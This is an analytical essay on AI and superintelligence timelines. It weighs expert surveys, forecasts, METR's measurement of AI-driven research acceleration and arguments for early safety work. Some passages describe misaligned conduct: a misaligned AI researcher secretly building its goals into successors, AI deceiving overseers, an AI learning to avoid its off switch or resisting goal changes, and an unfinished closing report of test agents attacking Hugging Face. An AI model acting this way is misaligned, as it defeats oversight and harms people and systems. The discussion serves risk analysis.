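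The sample may even have made the dates look too early. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that only 29 of the 170 respondents came from the most-cited list, and that people from the AGI conferences were the most willing to reply. Respondents to earlier polls were even more sceptical. At a 2006 conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of those who answered thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought machines would never do so. The futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted a "singularity", a point at which technological progress becomes incomprehensibly fast, for 2045, but Rees placed him at the edge of the visionary fringe or beyond it, as Burden (2023) recalls in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*.

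The academic's remark left out the uncertainty. Müller and Bostrom's four groups each gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by some date between 2020 and 2024. Müller and Bostrom also warned that predictions about AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, whenever people make them. "Probably a problem for the second half of the century" would have summarized the evidence better than a flat statement.

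### How the expected date of human-level AI moved

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has since run four surveys with a stricter definition. Respondents estimate when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone adopts them. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey, which drew replies from 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares it with the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts published the fourth in September 2026, and the Hungarian news site Portfolio gives its results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate survey from late 2019 that used a similar definition.

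| Answers from | What the machine can do | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| 2019 | Every or almost every task that people can do | 2060 |
| 2022 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2060 |
| 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
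| December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |

Until 2022, researchers' combined forecast put even human-level AI after 2050. The forecast date moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in the next 14 months. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out in those 14 months, but nobody knows how much of the change they caused.

The wording of the question changed the forecasts about as much as the passage of time did. In 2023, AI Impacts gave half of the respondents fixed probabilities and asked for the years, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for the probabilities. People who named years put even odds at about 2040, 17 years ahead, while people who named probabilities put them at about 2057, 34 years ahead. The published date of 2047 combines the two results, so the survey could have supported either side of the argument about 2050.

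An even larger gap appeared when AI Impacts asked about occupations instead of tasks. Respondents in 2023 gave even odds that machines could take over every occupation by 2116, almost 70 years later than their date for every task. In the newest edition, the dates are 2098 for occupations and 2042 for tasks. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the two dates ought to be close. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the gap. Thinking through particular jobs, such as surgery, may have made people more cautious, or they may have imagined employers replacing their staff despite instructions not to.

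These surveys also asked about the second step, from human-level AI to superintelligence. In 2023, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years after it could do every task, and a 60% chance after 30 years. These answers have hardly changed since 2016. If human-level AI arrives in 2042, a 30-year wait would put superintelligence in 2072. Supporters of the late-century claim can therefore still cite the surveys, but their argument now depends on a slow second step, because the forecast for the first has moved into the first half of the century.

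There are reasons to be careful with the latest figures. Only 10% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2024 replied, and Portfolio notes that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found in the peer-reviewed *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that most groups responded to the 2023 edition at similar rates, which is some reassurance about who chose to take part. The December 2024 answers were also nearly two years old when AI Impacts published them.

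### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives some of the latest dates for AGI. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers forecasts from April and May 2026, the median expert saw an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The panel's definition of AGI is demanding, since the system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

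Strictly speaking, the 80% is a forecast of what panellists will say. Similar wording caused confusion elsewhere in the project. A comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* explains that the average expert predicted that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The institute had presented this as the probability of the scenario and later corrected its report. For AGI, the difference between what panellists say and what happens is probably small, since they would presumably agree about a machine that outperformed nearly everyone.

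Other forecasts are much earlier. In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. OpenAI hopes to have an AI system that can advance AI research by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This target is for a narrower system than AGI, and companies have commercial reasons to sound confident.

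In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander puts the chance of AGI at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. That definition is easier to meet than the Forecasting Research Institute's, which may explain part of the 16-year difference between the two medians.

The detailed forecasts with the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research automates itself within a few years. In December 2025, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved its forecast for the full automation of coding about three to five years later. By April 2026, the group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland,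 Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, meaning roughly that an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform the top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is just short of superintelligence, which would have to outperform those experts by a wide margin. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

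These forecasts are unusual even among people who worry about AI. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very many people or overthrows the government. The magazine calls this an outlier and says most of the safety community expects extreme risks in a few years, not a few months. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger TheZvi, who takes the danger very seriously, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50% and thinks some people are overreacting.

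Two small polls asked about dates close to 2050. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers. Only 12.7% thought superintelligence might take more than 25 years, which would put it in the second half of the century, and 20.6% expected it in six to ten years. Another 5.9% thought it already existed, which suggests that some respondents defined superintelligence loosely. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg answered 60–80%, others considered the risk low, and a third group thought nobody knew enough to say.

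Past accuracy does not settle which forecasters to believe. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 predicted the year's progress very slightly better than people who expected it by 2030, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### From a date for AGI to a date for superintelligence

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel makes a useful test case, because its dates are among the most favourable to the late-century claim. An 80% chance of AGI this century, with half of that chance falling by 2050, gives:

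- AGI by 2050: 80% × 50% = 40%
- AGI between 2051 and 2100: 80% × 50% = 40%
- No AGI this century: 20%

This is only a rough guide, because the product of a panel's medians can differ from the median of its members' own products. Suppose three forecasters give AGI a 95%, 80% and 40% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 20%, 50% and 80% chance respectively of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the forecasters' own probabilities of AGI by 2050 are 19%, 40% and 32%, with a median of 32%. Real panellists may well differ in this way. Someone who thinks current methods will either succeed soon or fail altogether would give a low chance of AGI this century but expect it early if it comes.

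Superintelligence would come later than AGI, so its dates depend on the delay. For simplicity, suppose that the chance of AGI is the same every year from 2027 to 2050 (about 1.7 percentage points a year) and again from 2051 to 2100 (0.8 points a year). With a ten-year delay, superintelligence by 2050 requires AGI by 2040, and 14 years at 1.7 points comes to about 23%. The same calculation for other delays gives these results, with rounded figures:

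| Delay between AGI and superintelligence | Superintelligence by 2050 | Between 2051 and 2100 | Not this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 2 years | 37% | 42% | 22% |
| 10 years | 23% | 49% | 28% |
| 30 years | 0% | 56% | 44% |

With a two-year delay, superintelligence is almost equally likely to arrive in either half of the century. With a ten-year delay, it is about twice as likely to arrive in the second half as in the first. With a 30-year delay, the claim that it is a problem for the second half of the century is certainly true, but there is a 44% chance that it won't arrive this century.

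People who agree about AGI can still disagree about the late-century claim. Anyone who accepts Good's argument should expect a delay of a few years at most, while the AI Impacts respondents seem to expect one closer to 30 years. Oddly, the median respondent in 2023 also gave about even odds that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. A single fixed delay can't represent someone torn between two years and 40, so the rows are best read as separate possibilities.

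The claim that superintelligence belongs to the second half of the century is weaker if AGI arrives earlier. Alexander's probabilities for AGI imply about a 64% chance of superintelligence by 2050 if it follows AGI by ten years. The delay would have to be longer than 16 years for superintelligence by 2050 to be less likely than not.

Even on the panel's dates, a delay of ten years or less gives a 23% to 40% probability of superintelligence by 2050. That range is consistent with superintelligence probably coming later or not at all, but it is far too high to treat the first half of the century as safe.

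### Evidence that AI progress is speeding up

Forecasts are opinions, so they should be compared with measured progress in AI. One common measure is the time horizon, developed by the research non-profit METR. METR records how long skilled people take to complete software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds a given share of the time. At 80% success, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey in April 2026. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and gave even odds of eight hours by 2030. The superforecasters were more bullish than the experts on this question, expecting eight hours by 2028.

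Models have also improved very quickly on some difficult tests. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* gives the example of GPQA, a set of PhD-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. In mid-2023, the best models did only slightly better than guessing, but since early 2025 many have done better than human experts. However, exams of this kind have short questions with known answers, and they can't measure further progress once models pass them. METR has also begun to run out of tasks hard enough for the best models, and it considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

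The most relevant evidence concerns AI's contribution to AI research, since an intelligence explosion would have to begin there. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) weakened the sceptics' objection that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the speed of research. A few METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and interviewed some of its staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

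The main measurement, an index that combines many benchmark scores, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, mostly by helping human researchers.

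If AGI is 24 years away at the old pace, as the panel's median of 2050 implies, then doubling the pace and holding it there would bring AGI in about 12 years, or 2038. A pace 1.4 times as fast would bring it in about 2043. Neither case requires runaway acceleration. The example exaggerates the effect if the panellists had already expected some acceleration, and faster progress on benchmarks may not bring AGI closer at the same rate. Still, it shows how sensitive the late-century claim is to a modest, lasting change in pace.

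If AI keeps improving at AI research, the pace of progress would not stay constant. Lifland and colleagues take METR's figures to mean that AI has already made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Under their previous models, this had less than a 4% chance of happening so soon. They extrapolated from it in several ways, most of which gave a date between early 2027 and mid-2028 for the superhuman AI researcher. Several of these methods start from the same figures or from Anthropic's own reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

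### Evidence for a slower pace

METR thought the true acceleration could be anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also warned that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when the calculation includes other companies' models.

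Much of the acceleration also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. TheZvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. Outsiders cannot check the rest, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal, saying the details would help competitors go faster. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

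Anthropic's employees gave far higher figures in informal polls, estimating that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR rightly considered this very weak evidence. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and a company speeds up much less than its fastest workers do if they still have to wait for experiments to finish.

The sharpest criticism of the short timelines is that benchmarks overstate how well models do real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam used internal data on how OpenAI and Google employees use AI. The tasks that models could reliably complete there were far shorter than METR's horizons suggest. The length of the tasks that models could complete with 80% success at OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than in the *AI 2027* scenario or an extrapolation of METR's chart. Naam argues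 that this is because researchers build benchmarks from tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, whereas real work is messier.

Naam and METR could both be right. Naam compared the length of real tasks at two companies with forecasts, while METR measured the rate of improvement on clearly defined tasks at a third, Anthropic. If messy work is holding AI research back, Anthropic's scores could keep rising quickly without its models replacing its researchers. METR reported that models still could not make the most important contributions on their own. It also saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this conclusion, having changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study.

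Two prominent critics doubt that current methods will lead to AGI. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, does not think large language models are a viable path to human-level intelligence, the French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026. He also considers the risk of an AI takeover overblown. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he names centralised control of AI as the biggest danger, because whoever held that control would decide what information people see. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed in September 2026 that OpenAI's newest flagship model was AGI, according to the newspaper Expansión.

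Their criticism is a good reason to give later dates some weight. But a new approach could arrive in five years or in 50, so the late-century claim could be wrong even if LeCun is right about language models. Marcus's point is even weaker support for that claim, since almost every forecast discussed here assumes that AGI does not exist yet.

### Four dates that people run together

"When will superintelligence become a danger?" can refer to four different dates:

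- The arrival of AGI.
- The arrival of superintelligence.
- The loss of control, when people can no longer stop or correct AI systems.
- The last moment at which prevention would still work.

Loss of control could come years after superintelligence. In Scott Alexander's account of the *AI 2027* scenario (*Introducing AI 2027*, Astral Codex Ten), the intelligence explosion happens in 2027 or 2028, but a misaligned AI would move against humans only around 2030. Until then it would need people to run the economy that supplies its chips and electricity. A less capable AI, or slow adoption of robots, could lengthen this gap to decades. Alexander gives a 50% chance that businesses would need at least ten years after AGI arrives to use AI for half of knowledge work.

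People could also lose control of AI before superintelligence exists. 80,000 Hours argues that systems short of AGI could deceive and undermine people, and Carlsmith's argument does not require superintelligence either. Forecasting when superintelligence will arrive is therefore the wrong way to estimate when threats of this kind could arise.

The last moment for prevention is the hardest date to estimate, because people may not notice when it passes. Lifland and colleagues fear that a company might have a superhuman but misaligned AI researcher design its successors. If the AI secretly built its own goals into them, the decisive mistake would happen before any superintelligence existed. They also think China could probably steal the recipe for training such a system, and then no single company or country could prevent its spread by stopping its own work. TheZvi considers it unlikely but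 realistically possible that humanity will pass the point of no return in 2027.

Suppose that AGI arrived in 2040 and superintelligence in 2048, that people lost control in 2055, and that their last chance to prevent this was in 2047. The catastrophe would fall in the second half of the century, but waiting until then to prevent it would be several years too late, even before allowing for the time that safeguards take to develop.

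### What would still make the claim true

Progress might stall before AGI. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% of the researchers thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. Alexander, who expects AGI fairly soon, gives several reasons he could be wrong. Improvement may be harder near the top of the human range, where there is less material to learn from. AI may need to learn continuously on the job in a way that current workarounds cannot provide. He also expects the growth of computing power to slow around 2028, which would matter more if better algorithms depend on having more computers to test them. If any one of these problems went unsolved for several decades, that would be enough to delay AGI past 2050.

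The claim could also be true if AGI arrived early but superintelligence did not. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) leaves open whether progress will level off near human intelligence, and takes seriously the view that AGI might be a "normal technology", with effects comparable to those of the internet and time for society to adapt. A plateau of 20 or 30 years would make the claim true even if Metaculus were right about 2032.

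Governments and companies could also delay superintelligence on purpose. The AI Futures Project assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown in its forecast dates, and it has called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If countries reached such an agreement and it held for 25 years, superintelligence would become a problem for the second half of the century. But that delay would happen only because people had taken the problem seriously in the first half, so the possibility of a delay is not a reason to ignore the problem until then.

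Some of these possibilities should become easier to judge within a few years. If real-world task horizons continue to fall behind the benchmarks, and Anthropic's pace returns to its earlier level, the later dates will deserve more weight. If models begin to do the most important parts of AI research by themselves and progress accelerates again, the panel's median of 2050 will look much too late. A few more months of fast benchmark gains at one company would not show which of these is happening.

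## The argument that the danger is being created now

Superintelligence could arrive as late as 2080 and still be a danger that people are creating today. This is the early-action argument: choices made now shape the danger, so work on it cannot wait until it is near. There are at least four ways this could happen, and a reader can accept some of them and reject others:

- Later AI systems inherit the designs of earlier ones.
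- Competition between companies and countries intensifies, and the institutions that grow up around AI become hard to change.
- Safety research takes so long that it has to begin decades ahead.
- Some decisions close off options that people will later want.

### Designs that later systems inherit

Ó hÉigeartaigh's example is transparency. In his interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, he said that even if an AI system did better than a human at driving or medical diagnosis 90% of the time, he would want to know how it reached its answers, because its mistakes in the other 10% of cases could be serious. Engineers can make this easier, for instance by having a system give intermediate results at several stages. He thought that if they learned to do this with early systems, people would be more likely to understand later ones. He compared the goal to how professors far cleverer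 than he was had explained their ideas to him. He could not always follow their thinking, but they could break a conclusion into steps for him to check, and he would have been very worried if they could not explain it at all.

Language models provide a more recent example. Many write out their reasoning in words before they answer. The words don't always match how the model reached its answer, but they give people something to check. Suppose a developer found that models worked better when they reasoned in a form nobody could read, and rivals copied the idea. Later systems would probably use the same design, and any developer who went back to readable reasoning would have to accept a weaker model.

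People may also come to depend on a system before they understand it. Ó hÉigeartaigh pointed out that once AI runs a country's infrastructure or health service, switching it off is itself harmful. He compared such a system to an aircraft's autopilot, which nobody should turn off without being sure it is the right thing to do.

It is harder to believe that AI systems built several decades from now will inherit much from today's. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself described how AI researchers had moved from systems based on logic, to systems based on experts' rules, to machine learning. An engineer who made a rule-based system easy to understand in 1985 did nothing to make a neural network easier to understand in 2015. If superintelligence is 50 years away, its designers may have abandoned today's methods long before then.

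Shared standards tend to last longer than designs, because replacing a standard requires all its users to switch at about the same time. Forethought points out that early decisions about protocols and laws still shape the internet. In 2025, Forethought found that people had given very little thought to equivalent rules for AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves). Such rules might cover how to trace an agent to its user, or who is liable for the harm it does.

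### Competition and institutions that harden

If a technology brings growth but is dangerous, the companies or countries that take shortcuts on safety get ahead, and competition may push more careful ones to lower their standards too.

The AI industry has already become harder to slow down. In his 2024 talk, Ord said the leading laboratories were once quite academic and cautious. Language models then needed so much computing power that nobody could keep running such a laboratory as a non-profit or as a rich company's side project. The laboratories came to depend on corporate partners who wanted products quickly and more control over the agenda. The cost of computers caused this change in only about five years, without anyone choosing it as a safety policy.

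By September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for slower AI development. According to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and President Trump all opposed a broad slowdown. Zuckerberg argued that competition and liability already give laboratories enough reason to develop AI safely. This is plausible for faults that customers notice and courts can award damages for, but much less so for an existential catastrophe, because nobody could sue the company afterwards.

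One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that getting companies and countries to slow down could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. But the history of nuclear weapons suggests that even an entrenched race can be partly reversed. The world's stockpile of warheads began to fall in 1986, about four decades after the first bombs, though nobody knows whether there would be that much time to reverse an AI race.

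Institutions can last even longer than races. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives the example of the League of Nations. Its founders failed to prevent the Second World War, but they contributed to the creation and charter of the United Nations, which is still influential. The example is selective, because most founders of institutions leave much less behind, but it shows that a person can have a lasting influence without predicting the next hundred years in detail.

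The same permanence is a reason to choose early rules carefully, but it does not show that more rules are better. At a summit in New Delhi, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who helped start the research group Google Brain, accused companies of exaggerating the danger partly to get governments to block free models that compete with theirs (NDTV Profit, *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'*, 2026). Companies' motives can't show whether the danger is real, and many academics without a model to protect also worry about it. But if Ng is right about the motives, a hasty law could entrench the largest companies for decades.

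### Safeguards with a long lead time

Russell argues in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019) that the right time to worry about a problem depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem will occur. He says that if astronomers detected a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, then 50 years away, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on a solution. There would be a worldwide emergency project, because people couldn't know in advance how much time they needed.

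Russell has also compared humanity to someone who is out of the office. In TIME's retelling, an alien civilisation emails to say it will arrive in 30–50 years and gets an automatic reply that humanity will respond when it gets back.

Both comparisons are good replies to anyone who thinks a late date is enough reason to wait. However, they assume the danger is real, which sceptics dispute. Astronomers could calculate the asteroid's path and show it would do terrible damage, but nobody can calculate when superintelligence will arrive or whether it will be hostile. Engineers also know roughly how to deflect an asteroid.

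Even a visible threat might not produce the response that Russell expects. Ord once thought that people would unite against a clear danger such as an approaching asteroid. During Covid-19 people united at first, but politics soon divided them again, and he concluded that a common threat brings only a few months of unity. Anyone who plans to wait for an unmistakable warning about AI should probably expect unity to last no longer than it did then.

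A simple example shows how waiting can leave a safeguard unfinished when superintelligence arrives. Suppose the safeguard takes 15 years to prepare, and superintelligence has a 10% chance of arriving by 2035 and a 25% chance by 2045. These figures are invented, and many recent forecasts give earlier dates. The row for 2026 also assumes the chance rises evenly between 2035 and 2045, by 1.5 percentage points a year.

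| Work starts | Safeguard is ready | Chance of being too late |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2035 | 10% |
| 2026 | 2041 | 19% |
| 2030 | 2045 | 25% |

Starting in 2030 instead of 2020 raises the chance of being too late from 10% to 25%, although superintelligence will probably arrive after 2045. For someone deciding in 2026, waiting until 2030 adds six percentage points to that chance.

The example depends on five assumptions, some of which matter a lot. It assumes that the safeguard takes 15 years no matter when people start, does nothing until it is finished, and suits the machine that eventually arrives. It also assumes that the work doesn't change when the machine arrives, and that the danger begins then.

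If people had better tools in 2030 and needed only five years, they would finish in 2035, and the ten-year delay would not have made them any later. Early work may also be useless. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a project begun in 2020 suits the eventual machine, and that otherwise people have to start again in 2030. The chance of being too late is then 17.5%, halfway between the two original figures. If the project has only a 10% chance of being useful, the figure is 23.5%, so starting early barely lowers the risk.

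A safeguard that arrives too late makes catastrophe more likely, but not certain. Suppose that superintelligence has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe without the safeguard and a 5% chance with it. The ten-year delay matters only if superintelligence arrives between 2035 and 2045, which has a 15% chance. The delay therefore raises the risk of catastrophe by 15% of 15 percentage points, or 2.25 points. This is much less than the table might suggest, but it is still a very large risk to accept in order to start later.

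The example also helps test the late-century claim. If superintelligence had no chance of arriving before 2050, work on a 15-year safeguard could wait until 2035. Someone who insists on starting now must think either that early arrival is a real possibility or that safeguards take several decades. Both views are reasonable, but they need different evidence.

If superintelligence arrives later, it may not come with more warning. The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay describes a long period in which AI software barely improves while computers keep getting faster. People might conclude that the warnings had been exaggerated and give up on safety research. A software breakthrough would then have much more computing power available, and AI could pass human abilities quite suddenly.

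### Decisions that close off options

The Forethought paper focuses mainly on opportunities that disappear before or soon after superintelligence arrives. One reason is that early decisions become precedents. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and these could affect how many drones countries build later. Forethought also expects major agreements about outer space by around 2027. The last significant one has stayed in force almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, so countries might still be following the new ones when an intelligence explosion makes resources in space far more valuable.

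Other opportunities exist only while nobody knows who will win. If China and the United States were racing to build superintelligence, each could promise that, if it won, it would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A country that thinks it has a 20% chance of controlling everything would probably prefer a guaranteed 20% share, since losing the race could be disastrous. But they would have to make the deal before either wins, because a country that has already won gains nothing by sharing. Even then, a winner powerful enough to control everything may also be powerful enough to break its promise.

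Time lags can have the same effect. Countries take years to negotiate treaties. Politicians and chief executives usually hold their jobs for years, so the people in charge during an intelligence explosion may be those whom voters or company boards chose some time before it started.

Forethought accepts that waiting is sometimes right. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery enormously, there is little point in spending more on searching for drugs by hand. Forethought also sees limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which will probably come late in any period of rapid progress, though it thinks a few people should become experts in the field.

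Most of these examples concern who will hold power after superintelligence, and whether they will share it. They are good reasons to work early against permanent tyranny, but weaker reasons to think that anyone is causing a runaway today.

The choice of a superintelligence's goals would be the most permanent decision. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* argues that such a machine would try to stop people changing its goals, because it would judge any change by the goals it already had. A mistake in those goals might then last as long as the machine did. But people would choose the goals when they built the machine, so if it arrives in 2080, the choice will stay open until about then, unless earlier designs or agreements have narrowed it.

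### When to work on a distant risk

Early work also has disadvantages. The clearest account of them is *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), in which Ord, who takes the danger seriously, compares the reasons to work early with the reasons to wait.

The main reason to wait is poor foresight, which Ord calls nearsightedness. He imagines a researcher who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe. She may later find that AI was not the most important risk, that she chose the wrong part of the problem, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that laws mattered more than technical research. In any of these cases, she would have achieved more by waiting until she could see the threat clearly.

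Some kinds of work nevertheless pay most when people do them early:

- Setting direction. If a field is heading the wrong way, an early correction saves more effort than a late one.
- Improving skills and organisations. Someone who studies at the start of a career has more years in which to use what they learn.
- Building the field. Ord thinks that one early hour spent persuading other people to join could produce a hundred hours of work later.
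- Research in which each step depends on the last. Builders cannot put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are.

The case for long lead times rests on the last of these, which is the one Ord is least certain about. Examples from business suggested to him that such work needs to begin a couple of years ahead at most, far less than the 15 years in the example above. The comparison with business may be too optimistic, because a company building a familiar product knows roughly what the steps are, and safety researchers may not. If a safeguard also needs a treaty, negotiations could add years beyond the time needed for research.

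Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. Work on the field's growth or direction might be worth ten times as much if done early. If both figures use the same baseline, an hour spent building the field in 2014 was worth over a hundred hours of specific research. Ord offers these figures only to show how much timing can matter, not as measurements.

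He allowed exceptions for early research that may be necessary to find out whether a risk is credible, to give the subject academic respectability or to hold supporters' interest. He also warned that growing too fast may change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

Events since then fit his advice fairly well. In January 2015, Ó hÉigeartaigh's centre helped organise a conference of AI researchers, companies and policymakers. It led to an open letter, signed by thousands of research leaders, that called for more work on AI's benefits to society and its potential threats. The early meetings probably did more for AI safety research than any technical result from 2015, though nobody can say how many of today's safety researchers would be in the field without them.

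When Ord was writing, surveys put human-level AI about 25 to 35 years ahead. He recommended growth and direction for the next decade and specific research in the decades after that. The first decade ended in 2024, so by his schedule it is now time for specific research. Forecasts have also moved earlier, which is a reason to move to that research faster.

Someone who accepts the late-century claim would apply the same reasoning to a later date. If superintelligence will arrive in about 2075, it is further away now than human-level AI seemed to be in 2014. Specific research would still be limited by how poorly people can foresee what will be needed, but recruiting people and choosing a direction would still be valuable. The late-century claim therefore affects which early work is best, but it is a poor reason to do none.

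### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng had been sceptical about the risk of human extinction from AI long before his speech in New Delhi. In a February 2015 interview, now available as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he explained why he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil. He compared the problem to overpopulation on Mars, which might be crowded and polluted hundreds of years from now, with people dying there, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

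Andrew Ng repeated the comparison at a conference in 2016 (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). He told a US Senate forum in 2023 that the AI extinction warnings were science fiction, and said so again in September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*).

Russell replied that the comparison makes the danger look remote because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars. Companies and governments, however, are spending enormous sums on more capable AI. He thought a closer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there.

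This is a good answer to the suggestion that superintelligence is too far-fetched to consider, but a less complete answer to Ng's practical point. Ng told his interviewer that evil AI was so far away, perhaps hundreds or thousands of years, that he did not know how to work on it productively. This is a stronger form of Ord's worry about foresight. Russell's travellers know that they will need air, but researchers in 2015 knew much less about what a superintelligence would require.

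Ng's time scale has held up less well than his practical point. He argued in 2015 that human-level AI needed very different methods, because translation systems were trained on far more text than any person could read and still translated much worse than people. Methods did change, as he said they must, but it took only a few years. Language models are now excellent translators, and few forecasters now expect human-level AI to take centuries.

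### Did early work target the wrong systems?

The shift from game-playing agents to language models is a test of whether early safety work is wasted. Anyone who had spent years working out how to teach the older agents what people value would have found that language models had already learned this from human writing.

Ord pointed out that the change also created options that few people had planned for. A laboratory could build a safe AGI that was not an agent, then use it to help make agents safe. Governments could ban advanced agents and still allow other kinds of AI. Both remain possible in principle, but they have become harder to pursue now that companies have turned language models into agents and sell them widely.

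The objection is therefore right about work on particular designs, but weaker against work on problems that many designs share. One such problem, which researchers had already studied, is how to stop a system from avoiding its own off switch. Ó hÉigeartaigh illustrated it with an AI that is trying to cure cancer. Being switched off at random would probably not help it find a cure, so it might learn to avoid that, even though nobody gave it a desire to survive. The example applies whether the system learned from games or from books. The problem seemed less urgent when language models only answered questions, and became urgent again when they began to carry out long tasks.

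Some early predictions were right. Ord credits Russell with foreseeing that AI systems would read vast amounts of human writing, the same change that upset other plans.

This is only one test, and it covers about five years. If superintelligence is 50 years away, AI may go through several changes of this size first. Someone who expects superintelligence late in the century should therefore expect more of today's technical work to become irrelevant than someone who expects it in 2032.

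### Incidents and pauses in 2026

For most of its history, the argument for acting early was about systems that did not exist. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code and AI models. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

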